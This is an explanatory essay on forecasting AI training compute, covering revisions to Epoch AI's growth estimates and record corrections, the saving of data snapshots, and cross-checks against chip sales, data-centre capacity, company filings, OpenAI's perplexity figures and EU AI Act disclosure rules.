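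Cotra had written that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress of all the main inputs. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued that the model's range of dates was too narrow because it used fixed values for important growth rates instead of distributions. Using distributions would probably have shown how much the forecast depended on the rate of algorithmic progress, the input she had researched least.

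The newer estimate of threefold progress could also be wrong. The title of an Epoch AI newsletter calls software the least understood driver of AI progress, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. In the simple calculation above, sixfold progress cuts the shortest wait from 4.9 years to 3.8, while raising growth in physical compute from fourfold to fivefold cuts it only to 4.5. For this kind of forecast, checking the algorithmic rate is a better use of time than refining the compute records.

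### How the published growth rate has changed

Published rates for the growth of training compute have varied from 2.3-fold to 11.5-fold a year since 2018. The highest comes from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which reported that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The later figures come from Epoch AI and the researchers who founded it:

| Edition | Models | Period | Yearly growth |
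|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs | From 2012 | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Notable | 2010–2022 | 4.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large-scale | 2016–2022 | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | Notable | 2010–2024 | 4.1-fold |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | Ten largest | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold |
| Epoch AI, May 2024 | Ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0-fold |
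| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Used in its forecast of model counts | To 2025 | 4.6-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Notable | From 2010 | 4.4-fold |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Five largest language models | From 2020 | 5-fold |

The growth estimate fell from 11.5 to 4.4 mainly because the two figures cover different sets of models. OpenAI tracked the largest training runs, while the 2022 figure covers notable models of every size. OpenAI's series also peaked with AlphaGo Zero, and Epoch AI has since sharply lowered its compute estimate for that model, so current data would probably give slower growth for the same years.

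Comparing 2.3 with 4.2 is no more reliable, because the two rates use different selection rules and cover different periods, and the 4.2 rate excludes the two AlphaGo systems.

The figures for notable models since 2010 are much easier to compare. Epoch AI reports that they fell from 4.4 in 2022 to 4.1 in 2024, while the number of compute estimates behind them rose from 98 to 333. Some of the new estimates were for new models, and others filled gaps in earlier years. The interval was 3.8 to 5.3 in 2022 and 3.7 to 4.6 in 2024, so the small drop could easily be chance. The second interval is narrower partly because Epoch AI had switched from 95% to 90% intervals.

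By September 2025, Epoch AI's page for the dataset again gave annual growth as 4.4-fold. The 4.6 figure from that May is preserved in a dated copy, a chart by the investment firm BOND that shows only language models. BOND writes it as growth of 360% a year, which means that compute is multiplied by 4.6. A reader who took it to mean 3.6-fold growth would add seven months to the wait for a hundredfold increase. The real difference between 4.1 and 4.6 changes that wait by only three months.

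The rate rose to fivefold in 2026 because the dashboard now shows a different series, the largest language models since 2020. Epoch AI had already found 5.0-fold growth for that group in 2024. So the rates for notable models and for the largest language models have each stayed almost constant across editions.

That stability is reassuring about revisions, but it is weak evidence about the latest year, because a long average reacts slowly. If compute had grown 4.4-fold a year for fifteen years and then not at all for one, the average over all sixteen years would still be 4.0-fold a year. To find out whether growth has slowed, a forecaster has to look at the recent models directly.

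### Corrections to single records

Some important estimates have barely changed. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in May 2024, and its list of models above 10^25 FLOP still gave that figure in mid-2025. Its GPT-4 estimate only gained a digit, from 2 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^25.

The training compute estimate for GPT-4.5 rose from a benchmark-based 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the mid-2025 list to more than 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's table with data to September 2025. The old figure had already looked doubtful, because the same list's note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model, although Grok-3's estimate is seven times higher. In September 2025, Epoch AI also wrote that GPT-4.5 had probably cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4.

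The correction greatly changes the measured growth in compute from one OpenAI flagship to the next. With the old estimate, compute grew only 1.8-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which suggests that OpenAI had almost stopped following the trend. With the hardware-based range of 2.0–3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, it grew 3.2-fold to 4.1-fold a year, which suggests that OpenAI was only slightly below the trend.

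Epoch AI's ranking of GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 is still useful after the correction, but a forecaster who had used it to cap GPT-5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would need to raise that cap.

AlphaGo Zero's record probably changed because Epoch AI changed what it counts as training compute. The estimate fell 150-fold, far more than even the 31-fold margin of a Speculative label, so a decision to stop counting the simulated games is a more likely cause than an arithmetic mistake. Correcting a mistake would affect only this record. If Epoch AI now leaves out simulated experience, the same rule should apply to every game-playing system, and arguably to today's reinforcement learning too.

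Some estimates are explicitly subject to change. The mid-2025 list labeled its estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth as preliminary, while Meta was still training the model. Forecasters should leave such estimates out of growth-rate calculations, or at least out of any growth rate they plan to quote for years.

### How economists handle revised data

Economists have the same problem with national statistics, because governments revise figures such as GDP for years after first publishing them. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, solved it by compiling the main American economic series as they stood in each quarter since 1965, including the figures for all earlier years. A researcher can pick a quarter and see the data available to forecasters then.

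Running a method on an old snapshot of the compute data shows whether it would have worked with the information available at the time. Running it on several snapshots shows whether the result holds when the data are revised. A forecast can fail because its author reasoned badly or because the early data were wrong, and only running the method on the old snapshot can distinguish the two. Someone making a decision today should still use the newest data.

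In *Is Newer Better?*, Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2013) applied the second test to the Penn World Table, which economists use to compare incomes across countries. They found that estimates of a country's growth varied substantially between versions of the table, even though the underlying data and methods were very similar. The differences were larger for small countries and for single-year growth. Published studies that used long-run averages mostly gave similar results when repeated on another version, while those that used annual data were less robust.

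Compute data seem to follow the same pattern. The growth rate since 2010 hardly changed when Epoch AI tripled its estimates, but a single correction changed the rate between two OpenAI models by a factor of about two. Compute forecasters are in a harder position, though, because governments usually end up with much better data on an old quarter than they had at first, while OpenAI may never publish how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5.

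### Saving a snapshot

Epoch AI does not publish a history of its estimates. Its changelog has three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, all about changes to the documentation or the table's appearance. Each record has a "Last modified" date, but the date doesn't show whether the change was to the compute estimate or to something minor, such as the spelling of an author's name.

Epoch AI may have private copies of older versions, since the 2024 guide describes a script that saved the whole table to Epoch AI's own storage every month. A forecaster who needs an old version can ask Epoch AI for it or, failing that, use an outside copy, such as the one on DataHub dated 19 March 2026.

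Outside copies of the data need checking. DataHub gives about 21,600 rows for a dataset that contained fewer than 4,000 models, probably because it counted lines instead of records and many notes run over several lines. It also describes the frontier file as the most capable models of each period, although Epoch AI chooses them by compute.

It is safest for forecasters to save their own snapshot of the data. Epoch AI's sample code loads the current file from its website each time it runs. Forecasters should instead download the file once, put the date in its name, and keep it with their code and a copy of that day's documentation. They should also fill in the date of access in Epoch AI's suggested citation.

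The snapshot should include the documentation because the meaning of the columns changes. The 2024 guide gives training costs in 2020 dollars, while the copy on DataHub gives them in 2023 dollars. Using 2023 dollars raises every cost by the same proportion, so the growth rate stays the same, but mixing the two files would create false growth. Confidence levels were only loosely described before June 2024, so today's precise margins don't apply to files from before then.

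Charts, like forecasts, can change when the underlying data is revised. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the largest training run to date from Epoch AI's data and warns that the values for recent months can change. Adding models to the data can raise the line but not lower it, while correcting the largest model's estimate can lower the line for every month until a larger model appears.

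### Splitting the difference between two versions

With two snapshots, a forecaster can find out how much each kind of change contributed:

1. Run the forecast on the old file with the old rules, and confirm that it gives the published result.
2. Replace the old values with the new ones for models that appear in both files. The shift is the effect of corrections.
3. Add the models that are only in the new file but came out before the date of the old one. This gives the effect of additions.
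4. Switch to the new definitions, if there are any.
5. Add the models released since the old file. Whatever movement remains is new evidence about the world.
6. Repeat the steps in a different order. If the contributions change a lot, report a range for each.

Matching models between files by organisation can produce errors, because Epoch AI standardises names. For example, it has merged "Google Research" into "Google", so a script that matches on organisation would count one old record as a deletion and an addition. Matching on the link to the original paper is usually safer.

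A small version of this exercise needs only published figures. A forecaster in mid-2025, before Grok 4, would have started from Grok-3, which xAI released that February and which Epoch AI put at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The growth rate from that May was 4.6-fold. A forecaster in November 2026 would start from Grok 4 and use fivefold growth. Both want to know when a training run will reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP:

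| Starting model | Yearly growth | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6-fold | March 2028 |
| Grok 4 | 4.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Grok-3 | 5-fold | January 2028 |
| Grok 4 | 5-fold | May 2028 |

Changing the starting model moves the forecast date four months later, which reflects a real difference between the models. Grok 4 came out almost five months after Grok-3 but used only about 9% more compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have nearly doubled it. Changing the growth rate moves the date two months earlier, but only because Epoch AI switched to a different group of models to estimate growth. The two-month delay between the first and last rows combines both changes, so it understates the four-month delay due to new models alone.

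## Compare the estimates with separate evidence

Comparing two copies of Epoch AI's data shows what Epoch AI has changed, but it doesn't reveal errors that appear in both. To find those, a forecaster needs evidence gathered in another way. Chip sales, data centres, company accounts and developers' own disclosures all help, though none directly gives the training compute of a single model.

### What makes evidence separate

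Evidence can differ from Epoch AI's model records in its raw observations, its assumptions and the organisation behind it. Nvidia's revenue is a different observation from a paper about a training run. Turning revenue into chips requires a price per chip, which is a different assumption from utilisation. A different organisation matters because people who work together tend to trust the same leaks and analysts. The table grades the main sources against the model records:

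| Evidence | Raw observations | Assumptions | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Different | Different | Same |
| Data-centre capacity | Different, except for xAI's models | Mostly different | Same |
| Company accounts | Different | Few needed | Different |
| Compute used by each developer | Partly different | Partly different | Same |
| OpenAI's perplexity figures | Different | Different | Different |
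| Documents required by the EU's AI Act | Different | Different | Different, but confidential |

Epoch AI compiles the data on chip sales, data centres and developers' compute. These data can reveal a wrong figure in a model's record, but they are a weak test of Epoch AI's judgement.

### Chip sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI splits quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among chip generations, using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated chip price. It converts the total to H100-equivalents using each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations.

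Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Hopper match is weaker evidence for the model because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions after a bug fix left the model with more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed. The Blackwell estimate is 15% below Nvidia's figure. Adding the missing 460,000 chips would raise the world total at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, by roughly 6%.

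Other chip designers disclose less, and estimates for their chips have changed more. In early 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. It also raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPU chips by 36%, mostly because it now thinks Google switched to newer versions sooner than it had assumed.

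Outside analysts' figures provide a partial check on Epoch AI's chip counts. Epoch AI uses the counts to estimate how many components chipmakers needed, and reports that the annual totals are consistent with figures from JP Morgan, the research firm TrendForce and three others.

Official bodies provide raw records, such as the customs data that Epoch AI began using in October 2026 to estimate countries' shares of AI hardware. These records can also be wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. On its *Data Insights* page, Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with smuggling.

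New chip capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but that rate could soon change. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any sales from it. Contrary to a slowdown, the computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

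The world's total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that includes the surge of 2023. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for this rate but mislabels it as growth in chip production. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will approach that rate. Epoch AI's latest one-year figure for capacity is already 2.6-fold.

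### Data-centre capacity

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The amount of cooling equipment visible from above indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. This helps to date a site's growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the satellite-based model showed that Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026.

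Satellite images do not show who is using the chips. In May 2026, for example, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Evidence from the Memphis sites also cannot confirm Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4, because Epoch AI based those estimates partly on what it knew about xAI's chips.

A site's capacity limits how large a training run can be. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it reaches that amount in December 2026. To stay on that trend, a developer would need all of the largest known site for 100 days, unless it trained across several sites, ran for longer or used number formats shorter than 16 bits.

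### Company accounts and filings

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The evidence for the Anthropic estimate is much stronger.

Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same period a year earlier. Second-quarter costs rose fourfold. But the accounts end on 30 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), so Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter must come from a later source. A forecaster should identify that source before using the figure.

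OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Press reports put its cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. By these figures, spending grew 2.4-fold in 2025 and would grow 3.1-fold in 2026 if OpenAI spends as planned.

Anthropic's own figures also allow a test of Epoch AI's earlier work. Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving users, the latter inferred from a reported profit margin. Leaked figures later put infrastructure spending at $7.3 billion, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026), so the estimate was only about 7% too low. OSNews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* (2025) relays journalist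 Ed Zitron's report that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud through September 2025. That figure is only a minimum for Anthropic's compute spending because it leaves out Google's cloud.

The financial accounts of the companies that buy most of the chips suggest faster growth than the chip data. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). With performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year, that increase could have bought 3.2 times as much new capacity, compared with 2.5 times in the chip data. Both numbers could be right, because capital investment also covers buildings and power equipment, and companies may pay for some of it long before the chips arrive. But if chip deliveries catch up with spending,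 a forecast that assumes 2.5-fold growth will be too low.

### Why spending does not give the compute of one run

A final training run takes up only a small part of a developer's budget, and company accounts rarely report its share. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, but the prospectus does not separate them.

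Prices also vary too much for a fixed conversion from spending to compute. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips (about 280,000 H100-equivalents), or $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. In August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis found prices of $1.30–1.60 in long contracts. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, puts the SpaceX price at about twice the short-term market rate, which had risen 40% since February. Anthropic is also paying more for scarce compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). If a developer's spending quadruples in a year but its average price rises by half, its compute grows only 2.7-fold.

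Future spending is even harder to determine because the prospectus redacts Anthropic's total spending commitment. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that two outside totals, $518 billion and $807 billion, measure different things.

### How much compute each developer uses

Epoch AI also estimates the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. The figures are in H100-equivalents:

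| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's chips and a rough share for DeepMind |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | An OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta's chips and a rough share for the lab |
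| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | Company statements and satellite images |

The combined total grew 4.2-fold in 2025. If each developer had used a constant share of its compute for its largest training run, training compute would have grown at about that rate, which is close to Epoch AI's trend. But that share may have fallen. Epoch AI says research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and its earlier spending estimates imply about 70% in 2024. On those figures, OpenAI's research and development compute would have grown only about 3.2-fold.

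The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence. The company disclosed 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, then divides the capacity by the power each type of chip needs.

Epoch AI checked the power-based estimates of OpenAI's compute against the company's reported cloud spending and the price of chip time. The spending method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, almost the same as the power method, but it gives 506,000 for the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 by the power method. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the power method, a difference that a forecaster who checked only the latest level would miss.

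The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more. In its memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. One possible explanation from Epoch AI is that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. The newer accounts support this, since they imply that about two thirds of Anthropic's 2025 spending came in the second half. But if OpenAI's spending grew steadily, Anthropic still spent only about half as much as OpenAI in those months. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, different accounting or an error in the memo would have to explain the rest of the gap.

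### Can the largest run keep outgrowing the chip supply?

If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. The share is still small. Training Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s running for 100 days. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers added about 13 million that year. Grok 4's chips amounted to 0.8% of that addition.

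No developer can get all the new chips, and each one also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. The table shows when the share would reach various limits if it doubled every year from July 2025 and runs stayed at 100 days:

| Limit for one run | Equivalent in 2025 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a year's new chips | Two fifths of OpenAI's compute | Early 2028 |
| 10% | Three quarters of OpenAI's compute | Early 2029 |
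| 20% | More than any of the five developers had | Early 2030 |
| 100% | All the new chips in the world | Mid-2032 |

Doubling the limit adds only one year before the largest run reaches it, so a forecaster doesn't need to know the limit precisely. The growth rates matter more. If chip capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the largest run would not reach the 10% limit until 2031. Longer runs would also delay reaching the limit, because they need fewer chips at once. If runs lengthened 1.4-fold a year until they lasted about nine months, the largest run would reach the 10% limit in mid-2030.

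Once training runs reach the limit, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless they use chips more efficiently. A 10% limit would not delay a run with 100 times Grok 4's training compute, which fivefold annual growth reaches in May 2028. It would delay a run with 10,000 times Grok 4's compute from spring 2031 to autumn 2032.

The chip supply could instead grow faster. If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending on chips would have to grow 3.4-fold a year for new capacity to grow fivefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI investment at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Two years of 3.4-fold growth would raise that share to more than 10%. Epoch AI thinks even sustaining fourfold compute growth would require AI to accelerate the economy dramatically.

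Epoch AI runs its own version of this check on whole companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, they will reach that share in just over three years.

Growth in the compute used for the largest training run may already have slowed. Even the LessWrong estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for mid-2026 is only 2.6 times the compute used for Grok 4 eleven months earlier. New chip capacity grew about 2.3-fold over a period of that length, so on these figures the largest run's share of that capacity hardly rose.

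### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published perplexity measurements that no outsider could have made. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

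These figures are independent of Epoch AI on all three counts, but they don't include FLOP, parameter counts or amounts of training data. Converting perplexity to compute requires knowing how fast perplexity falls with compute and the lowest value it can reach, which OpenAI does not know. If the gap between perplexity and that minimum shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.15, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take 7 times as much compute with a minimum of 0.3, but about 80 times as much with a minimum of 0.6. Either result would be an estimate of effective compute, because better algorithms also lower perplexity.

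The measure also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the gains from reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier.

Companies can't easily compare scores either. *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* in the Hindustan Times explains that OpenAI tested its models on a fixed snapshot of company code. Developers also split text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test text and token system, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model.

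The scores are still a rough check on compute estimates. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, which fits well with the hardware evidence that GPT-4.5 was an unusually large run but poorly with the old benchmark-based estimate.

### What the EU requires developers to document

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources they used for training, for example in FLOP, as well as training time and energy use. The public sees little of this information. Developers must give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, and officials must keep it confidential. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

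Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of documents, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Neither has to include the model's training compute.

Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being on the list suggests that a model passed 10^25 FLOP but does not prove it, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

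Even developers who publish their models may not publish details such as the hardware they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found that few developers had disclosed their hardware.

### When the sources disagree

If two sources measure the same quantity and neither is clearly better, the forecaster should widen the interval to cover both. For OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, the power and spending methods together give a range of about 280,000 to 770,000 H100-equivalents.

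If the sources imply different futures, modeling both is better than averaging them. In one scenario, the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year and reaches 100 times Grok 4's compute in May 2028. In the other, its growth since Grok 4 has only matched that of new chip capacity, and it reaches that level in July 2030. Averaging the two growth rates, much as Kumar and Manning combined chip-stock growth with the training trend, gives early 2029, which matches neither scenario. Assigning a probability to each scenario shows readers that the sources disagree.

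Sometimes a forecaster can use a better-measured quantity instead of guessing the compute of a secret training run. A forecast of the world's chip capacity can start from company revenue, and a forecast of OpenAI's total compute can start from its power disclosures. These quantities suit questions about how many AI systems the world could run, or how soon chip supply will limit developers. Legal thresholds apply to single models, so forecasts about them still need an estimate of the share of a developer's compute that goes into one run. That share should appear as a separate input with its own uncertainty interval, because it may be the least certain number in the forecast.
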